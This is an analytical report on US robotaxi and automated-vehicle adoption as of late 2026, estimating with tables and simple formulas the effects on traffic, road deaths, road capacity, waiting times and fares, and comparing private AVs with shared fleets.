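Regulators and the public react to single events, regardless of overall crash rates. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her along the road. Cruise stopped driverless service that month and did not report the crash fully to NHTSA, which later imposed a consent order. In 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation after a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. California's freeway ban that November took Waymo off freeways in every state. A rider who depends on robotaxis to get to work can therefore suddenly lose part of the service because of a problem hundreds of miles away, a risk that car owners don't face.

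A serious fault would also be hard to spot early in the federal data. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of reports by hand, and published results for 2024 in the middle of 2026. NHTSA's 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports, but companies still do not have to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report it by month and city, separating miles driven with a human supervisor from those without. With those figures, a regulator could see a company's crash rate rise within weeks of a bad update.

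## Adoption rates and how each benefit depends on them

Waymo's safety record covers 271 million miles, a distance that Americans together drive in about 43 minutes. Cars that make up so little of the traffic can't do much to change a country's road deaths, emissions or congestion, however good they are. The larger effects depend on how many people use automated vehicles (AVs), and forecasters have been predicting wide use for the past ten years.

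### Early forecasts

In September 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that automated vehicles would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In 2021 human drivers still provided almost every Lyft ride, and about 92 percent of American households have a motor vehicle today.

In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), James Arbib and Tony Seba of the think tank RethinkX predicted that fleets of electric AVs would carry 95 percent of US passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving them, and that the number of cars would fall from 247 million to 44 million. They expected households to switch because rides would be much cheaper than buying a new car. Robotaxis now account for about 0.005 percent of US vehicle miles driven with someone aboard. To reach 95 percent in four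 years, that share would have to grow almost twelvefold every year.

High fares explain much of the gap between the forecast and actual adoption. Waymo's average fare of about $5.20 a mile is several times the cost of driving one's own car, so the saving that was supposed to persuade people to switch does not exist yet. Arbib and Seba counted their ten years from regulatory approval, which has come state by state, so the forecast date could arguably move to the mid-2030s, but a later date would not fix the assumption about cost.

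Companies also miss forecasts of their own growth. Waymo (2025) said in December 2025 that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 it was providing a little over half that, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's weekly rides grew quickly and then levelled off, at least in the company's public figures. It reported 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026, 500,000 in late March and still "more than half a million" in November. By then it operated in 15 American cities, with 15 more to follow, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

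FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, estimates that Waymo gives between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week. Waymo's driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the spring to 6 million by 24 November, and its fleet grew from 3,871 vehicles in June to 4,488. But miles have been a poor guide to rides this year. In California, Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. In September, its record month there, it averaged about 357,000 rides a week, only 8 percent above April's peak. The lower end of FutureSearch's range therefore seems more likely.

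Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimates a much higher total of 4 million rides a month by assuming that the San Francisco Bay Area alone has 1.4 million and scaling up by fleet size. State filings show roughly 1.4 million rides a month for all of California, so the estimate is probably too high by at least a third.

Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week. Waymo's vehicles drive 6 million, or 0.0095 percent of that, and about half of those miles are without a passenger. Even in California, Waymo's 33.3 million miles in a quarter were about 0.04 percent of the roughly 80 billion that people drive. Within San Francisco, however, Waymo has 22 percent of ride-hailing trips.

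Including other operators would not change the national figure much. Tesla does not publish enough data to calculate its share of miles. Its service area in Houston was about 250 square miles in October 2026, as Lambert reports, roughly five times the size of Waymo's there in September. A company can expand its service area without adding cars, though, and Tesla has had far fewer cars than Waymo in San Francisco. In China, Baidu reported about 250,000 fully driverless Apollo Go rides a week in the autumn of 2025, the same level Waymo had reached that spring.

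Adoption can also fall. Popa reports that California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from freeways starting 11 November, after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 and another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had stopped freeway rides in May for a similar reason and resumed them in late July. Weekly rides in California averaged about 9 percent lower in July and August than in June, which Hubbard links to that pause.

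### How fast the share could grow

The table shows how long robotaxis would take to reach a given share of today's US driving, starting from Waymo's 6 million miles a week. Rides in California grew by 50 percent in the year to September 2026. Waymo's rides more than tripled in 2025 (Waymo, 2026).

| Yearly growth in robotaxi miles | 1% of US miles | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 years | 17 years | 21 years |
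| 100% | 7 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 200% (tripling) | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

No service grows at a constant rate for long, so the last two columns are better read as illustrations than forecasts. The differences between the rows still matter because nobody knows which row applies.

S&P Global forecasts that robotaxis will provide about 10 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Assuming Americans take about 3.5 billion ride-hailing trips a year, that would be 6.7 million robotaxi rides a week, about 13 times as many as Waymo reports. To reach that level, robotaxi companies would have to almost double their rides every year. Waymo grew faster than that in 2025, but its growth in California has since been slower.

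Even if S&P Global's forecast is right, robotaxis would have almost no effect on national traffic in 2030. Waymo drove about 8.2 miles in California for each ride in the third quarter, including empty miles. At that rate, 10 percent of ride-hailing trips would come to 2.9 billion miles a year, or 0.09 percent of US driving.

Private AVs would spread slowly because Americans replace their vehicles slowly. They own about 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new car from tomorrow were an AV, replacing the whole fleet would take about 18 years. If the AV share of sales instead rose steadily from zero to 100 percent over 15 years, AVs would make up at most 41 percent of cars by the end. Their share of miles would be somewhat higher, since people drive newer cars more.

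Robotaxis can get around this because each one drives about 70,000 miles a year, six times as far as the average American vehicle. About 470,000 of them could drive 1 percent of US miles. That is about 3 percent of a year's vehicle sales, so factories could easily build them, but it is more than 100 times Waymo's fleet. At $100,000 each, the cars would cost $47 billion. Hong reports that Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October, while the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in one quarter.

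The need for remote staff may also limit growth. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's remote team helped its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in California in both the second and third quarters. If automated vehicles drove 1 percent of US miles and needed help at the same rate, they would make about 440,000 requests a day.

### Lives saved

Preventing crashes does not require a large market share, because a robotaxi that avoids a pedestrian does so whether or not other cars are automated. The number of lives saved should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the miles that AVs take over:

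**Lives saved = road deaths × share of miles taken over × reduction in the death rate**

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. How much automated vehicles would reduce that number is uncertain, because even Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show their effect on deaths. The table uses reductions of 50 and 80 percent. The last column also allows for empty miles at today's share of 44 percent.

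| Share of today's miles taken over | Lives saved a year, AVs 50% safer per mile | AVs 80% safer per mile | AVs 80% safer, with 44% empty miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 320 | 260 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,600 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 16,000 | 12,900 |

Empty miles matter more if the cars are less safe. At a 1 percent share, robotaxis that were only 50 percent safer and drove 44 percent of their miles empty would save about 40 lives a year, compared with 200 if they drove no empty miles.

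These figures assume that AVs replace average drivers on average roads, which they don't. Drunk drivers are involved in about 30 percent of American road deaths. Suppose, as an illustrative guess, that they drive 1 percent of all miles. If robotaxis replaced a quarter of those trips, they would account for 0.25 percent of national miles and save nearly 3,000 lives, more than nine times as many as they would by replacing 1 percent of ordinary driving. They would save fewer lives if they mostly replaced sober Uber drivers.

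The safety benefit per mile also depends on where the cars drive, and it would shrink as robotaxis spread to quieter places. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury crashes over about 270 million miles. At that rate, robotaxis covering 1 percent of US driving would prevent roughly 100,000 injury crashes a year, or 6 percent of the 1.7 million that NHTSA estimates nationwide. Automating 1 percent of ordinary miles is very unlikely to prevent that many. Waymo drives on busy city streets, where injury crashes are frequent, and its human benchmark includes crashes that nobody reported to the police.

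As AVs are adopted, the percentage drop in two-car collisions could at first exceed the AV share of traffic, because an AV that avoids a collision also protects the other driver. If AVs make up 10 percent of traffic and cars meet at random, 19 percent of encounters involve at least one AV. At 50 percent, the figure is 75 percent. An AV can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

### What 49 simulation studies found

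Simulations suggest the opposite curve, with small safety gains at first and larger ones as adoption rises. *Advancing safety through connected and autonomous vehicles* (Taheri et al., 2026) combined 49 studies from 2015 to 2024 in which researchers simulated traffic with different shares of connected and automated vehicles and counted conflicts. A conflict is a near miss, usually defined by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Another common measure is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it.

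| Automated share of vehicles | Fewer conflicts, average of the studies | Fewer conflicts, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| 70% | 38.7% | 28.5% |
| 90% | 49.0% | 39.4% |

Taheri et al. checked whether studies with disappointing results seemed to be missing, and added estimated results to fill the gaps. They also removed results that had too much influence on the average. One simulation of freeway merging had found 89 percent fewer conflicts when 30 percent of vehicles were automated, and removing it cut the average reduction at that share from 18.5 to 8.0 percent. The average is uncertain because one study can more than double it.

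The correction for missing studies may be too strong at low market shares. Taheri et al. calculated each result's margin of error with a formula meant for proportions, which makes improvements near zero look precise and improvements near 50 percent look imprecise, regardless of the study's quality. Small improvements therefore cluster among the "precise" results, producing the same lopsided pattern that missing studies would. The pattern fades at high market shares, where improvements are nearer 50 percent, as expected if the formula caused it. The formula also cannot be used for a simulation in which conflicts increased.

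A curve that Taheri et al. fitted to the averages explains 99 percent of their variation, but there are only nine averages, and the studies behind each one differ widely. Extending the curve to full adoption gives a reduction of about 45 percent, far less than the 82 percent fall in injury crashes that Waymo reports with a tiny market share.

The two numbers measure different things. The simulations mix vehicles at all levels of automation, from Level 1 up, and many assume that the vehicles share data by radio, which becomes more useful as more of them do it. Time to collision is also a better measure of risk for human drivers than for automated ones. A computer that reacts in a fraction of a second can safely follow another car at a distance that would be a near miss for a person, so the simulation may record a conflict where there is little danger. Simulations can also understate the danger,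 because simulated AVs usually don't misread a flooded street or a school bus. Taheri et al. describe their results as indicative, and the road record is better evidence of how safe a robotaxi is. The simulations are more useful for studying how automated cars affect one another, because no city has enough of them to show this.

### Road capacity

Higher road capacity is the clearest example of a benefit that requires many AVs. A lane's capacity depends on the headway, the time between one car passing a point and the next. Human drivers on a busy freeway leave about 1.8 seconds, which allows 3,600 / 1.8 = 2,000 cars an hour. Two automated cars that communicate could leave perhaps 0.9 seconds, because the second would know at once that the first was braking.

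The short gap requires both cars to be automated. If a share p of cars is automated and they are mixed at random, the chance that a car and the one ahead of it both qualify is p × p:

**Average headway = p² × short gap + (1 − p²) × human gap**

| Automated share of cars on the road | Average headway | Cars per lane per hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 seconds | 2,000 | – |
| 10% | 1.79 seconds | 2,010 | 0.5% |
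| 50% | 1.58 seconds | 2,290 | 14% |
| 75% | 1.29 seconds | 2,780 | 39% |
| 100% | 0.90 seconds | 4,000 | 100% |

Half of the gain in road capacity comes only after about 82 percent of cars are automated. At low adoption, capacity could even fall. If AVs drove cautiously, staying 2.2 seconds behind every car they followed, a 10 percent share would cut capacity by about 2 percent.

Reserving a lane for communicating AVs would increase road capacity sooner. Every car in the lane would follow another AV, so the lane could carry 4,000 cars an hour even if AVs were a small minority overall. Taheri et al. recommend such lanes for the early years. But a reserved lane would carry more traffic than an ordinary one only if more than 2,000 AVs an hour used it, which is about a quarter of the traffic on a four-lane road that already carries 8,000 cars an hour.

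City streets would gain less capacity than freeways, since junctions and traffic lights limit their traffic more than following distances do. Robotaxis currently add nothing to freeway capacity in the United States because Waymo has taken them off freeways.

### Traffic against capacity

Robotaxis add traffic from the first ride, but they add little road capacity until they are common. If they take over 10 percent of car travel and drive 44 percent of their miles empty, total traffic rises by 7.9 percent. They then make up 17 percent of the cars on the road, because they drive more miles than the cars they replaced, and the headway formula gives a capacity gain of 1.4 percent. If they take over 50 percent of car travel, traffic rises by 39 percent and capacity by 26 percent.

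On these assumptions, capacity catches up with traffic only when robotaxis account for about 80 percent of car travel. If they drove only 25 percent of their miles empty, capacity would catch up at about 43 percent. Either way, congestion gets worse for a long period before it could improve, and travellers may fill any new road space with extra trips. Naz and Mattingly's average increase in driving of about 6 percent also far exceeds the capacity gain at a 10 percent share.

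Even doubling a lane's capacity may move few additional people. A lane today carries 3,000 people an hour if its 2,000 cars average 1.5 people each. If it carried 4,000 cars, all robotaxis, with 44 percent empty and the others averaging 1.4 passengers, it would move about 3,100 people. Empty cars might avoid the busiest lanes at rush hour, which would help, but they sometimes have to drive back for the next commuter in a busy direction.

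### Waiting times

Waiting times improve much sooner, and they depend on the number of cars nearby instead of the national share. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is:

**Distance = 0.5 / √(free cars per square mile)**

The table applies this to Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets in September 2026, which Herger reproduces. The assumptions are that a third of the cars are available, that the drive is 30 percent longer than the straight-line distance, and that cars average 15 miles an hour. Most of the fleet and area figures are minimums.

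| | Cars | Square miles | Cars per square mile | Drive to the rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 900 | 120 | 7.5 | 1.6 minutes |
| San Francisco | 1,200 | 330 | 3.6 | 2.4 minutes |
| Austin | 300 | 150 | 2.0 | 3.2 minutes |
| Phoenix | 500 | 350 | 1.4 | 3.8 minutes |
| Orlando | 50 | 60 | 0.8 | 4.9 minutes |

Real waits are longer than calculated, because the nearest free car is not always the one sent, and at busy times far fewer than a third of cars are free. In California the drive to a pick-up averages about 0.8 miles, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 in this calculation. The ranking should still hold. Phoenix has more cars than Austin but spreads them over more than twice the area, so its riders wait longer.

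Moving all 3,800 of Waymo's cars to the Bay Area would leave the national share unchanged but shorten the drive to pick up a rider there by more than 40 percent. Halving that distance takes four times as many free cars, so the first few hundred cars in a city shorten it the most.

Robotaxis could cover the country's cities while driving only a small share of its miles. Urban areas cover about 105,000 square miles and contain about 80 percent of Americans. Covering them all at the low density of Orlando's robotaxi fleet would take about 88,000 cars, which at 70,000 miles each a year would drive about 0.2 percent of US miles. People without cars could then get a ride within a few minutes almost anywhere in urban America, even though robotaxis would have barely affected traffic or road deaths. However, suburban cars might not find enough paying passengers. If the service became popular, fewer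 cars would be free, so the operator would have to keep adding more.

### When fare rules hold adoption down

Adoption also depends on fares, which in turn depend on adoption because a company has to spread the cost of its depots, software and cars over its riders. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) examines what happens when a government regulates fares in such a market. It models a city where everyone commutes along one road with a bottleneck at its end and wants to arrive at the same time. Each commuter chooses when to leave and whether to drive or take a shared automated vehicle (SAV).

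Drivers pay for parking and find time in the queue a burden. SAV riders pay a fare and wait for a pick-up, but time in the car bothers them less, and their cars use less road capacity. One company runs the SAVs and pays a fixed cost plus a small cost for each ride, so its average cost per ride falls as it gains riders.

A regulator might require a fare that exactly covers costs:

**Fare = cost of one more ride + (fixed cost / number of riders)**

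In an invented example that follows the model's equations, each ride costs the company $4 and its fixed costs are $16,000 a day. The first commuters would switch to an SAV at a fare just under $14. For every 1,000 riders who switch, the fare that the next would accept falls by $1, because the queue contains fewer ordinary cars and being able to relax in it is worth less.

| Riders a day | Highest fare the last rider would accept | Fare that covers costs |
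|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 | $20.00 |
| 2,000 | $12 | $12.00 |
| 5,000 | $9 | $7.20 |
| 8,000 | $6 | $6.00 |
| 9,000 | $5 | $5.78 |

If the rule takes effect when there are only 1,000 riders, it sets a fare of $20, which nobody will pay. Riders leave, the fixed cost is split among fewer people, and the fare rises again until no riders are left. Above 2,000 riders, the fare is lower than riders would accept, so more people join and the fare keeps falling until 8,000 riders pay $6.

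If it set its own fares, the company would charge $9, carry 5,000 riders and earn $9,000 a day. Satsukawa and Takayama therefore suggest letting it do so until it has built up its ridership, then imposing the rule. In the example, the fare would then fall from $9 to $6. A fare of $4 would attract 10,000 riders, but the government would have to cover a loss of $16,000 a day.

The early stage of the example resembles today's market. Hong reports that Alphabet's division for Waymo and several other ventures had $372 million in revenue and a $2.05 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. If Waymo were the whole division, a rule that fares must cover all costs would multiply fares by about 6.5. Much of the division's spending pays for engineering and expansion rather than current rides, so the rule would also penalize a company for investing.

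The model leaves out the risk that Smith and Wansley warn of, that a popular service becomes harder to regulate the longer governments wait.

The paper also argues that more adoption is not always better. SAV riders mind queues less than drivers do, so they choose the most popular arrival time, and each additional rider makes that time worse for the others. When the comfort of the ride matters more than the road space SAVs save, a higher fare that keeps some people driving can lower the total cost to society. Widening the road may also make everyone's commute more expensive if the shorter queue draws riders back to their own cars, leaving fewer SAV riders to share the fixed cost. Economists have long described the same paradox for trains that compete with roads.

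The bunching of SAV riders could also bring capacity gains earlier than the headway calculation suggests. That calculation assumes random mixing, but AVs that travel at the same time follow one another more often. Satsukawa and Takayama, however, assume that the gain is the same at any level of adoption. In their numerical example, an SAV uses only a hundredth of the capacity that an ordinary car does, whereas halving the gap between vehicles would reduce it to half. Their model also fixes the number of commuters and the wait for a pick-up, and represents empty driving, at most, as a reduction in road capacity. The warning about timing does not depend on these assumptions, because it follows from high fixed costs, which robotaxi companies certainly have.

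### Private AVs or shared fleets

A forecast that AVs will carry half of all car travel leaves out most of what a planner needs to know. The table compares four ways of reaching that share. In these scenarios, private AV owners drive 18 to 40 percent more, as Shatnawi and colleagues' figures imply. Robotaxis carry one party at a time, and the pooled fleet averages 1.5 parties per occupied car. Every AV has a death rate 80 percent below that of human drivers, and each shared AV travels 70,000 miles a year.

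| Half of today's car travel moves to | Change in total traffic | AVs needed | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AVs | +9% to +20% | 145 million | 14,400–15,300 |
| Robotaxis, 44% empty | +39% | 42 million | 12,900 |
| Robotaxis, 25% empty | +17% | 31 million | 14,700 |
| Pooled fleet, 25% empty | −6% | 21 million | 16,400 |

The number of lives saved differs by only about a quarter between the best and worst rows, while the change in traffic ranges from a small decrease to an increase that would overwhelm many cities. Safety is therefore a reason to want AVs of either kind, but it helps little in choosing between them.

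The effect of private AVs could easily be worse than their row shows. The Sacramento households with chauffeurs drove about 60 percent more, which would raise total traffic by 30 percent. The robotaxi rows leave out new trips because fares discourage them. If fares fell to about 20 cents a mile, which is what an extra mile costs a car owner, robotaxi riders would travel more too.

Shared fleets need fewer vehicles, but they may not be quicker to build because each vehicle wears out sooner. A robotaxi that drives 70,000 miles a year reaches 200,000 miles in less than three years, so a fleet of 31 million would need about 11 million new cars every year, two-thirds of current US sales.

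At the same national share, robotaxis would concentrate in cities, where their empty miles do the most harm, while private AVs would concentrate in suburbs and along freeways, where shorter gaps between cars could add capacity. On a commuter freeway where 80 percent of cars were automated, private AVs could raise capacity by about 47 percent, even if the national share were below half.

Private AVs don't shorten anyone's wait for a ride, and they would go first to households that can afford them. A small shared fleet would help the 28 million Americans who depend on transit more than a much larger number of AVs owned by other people.
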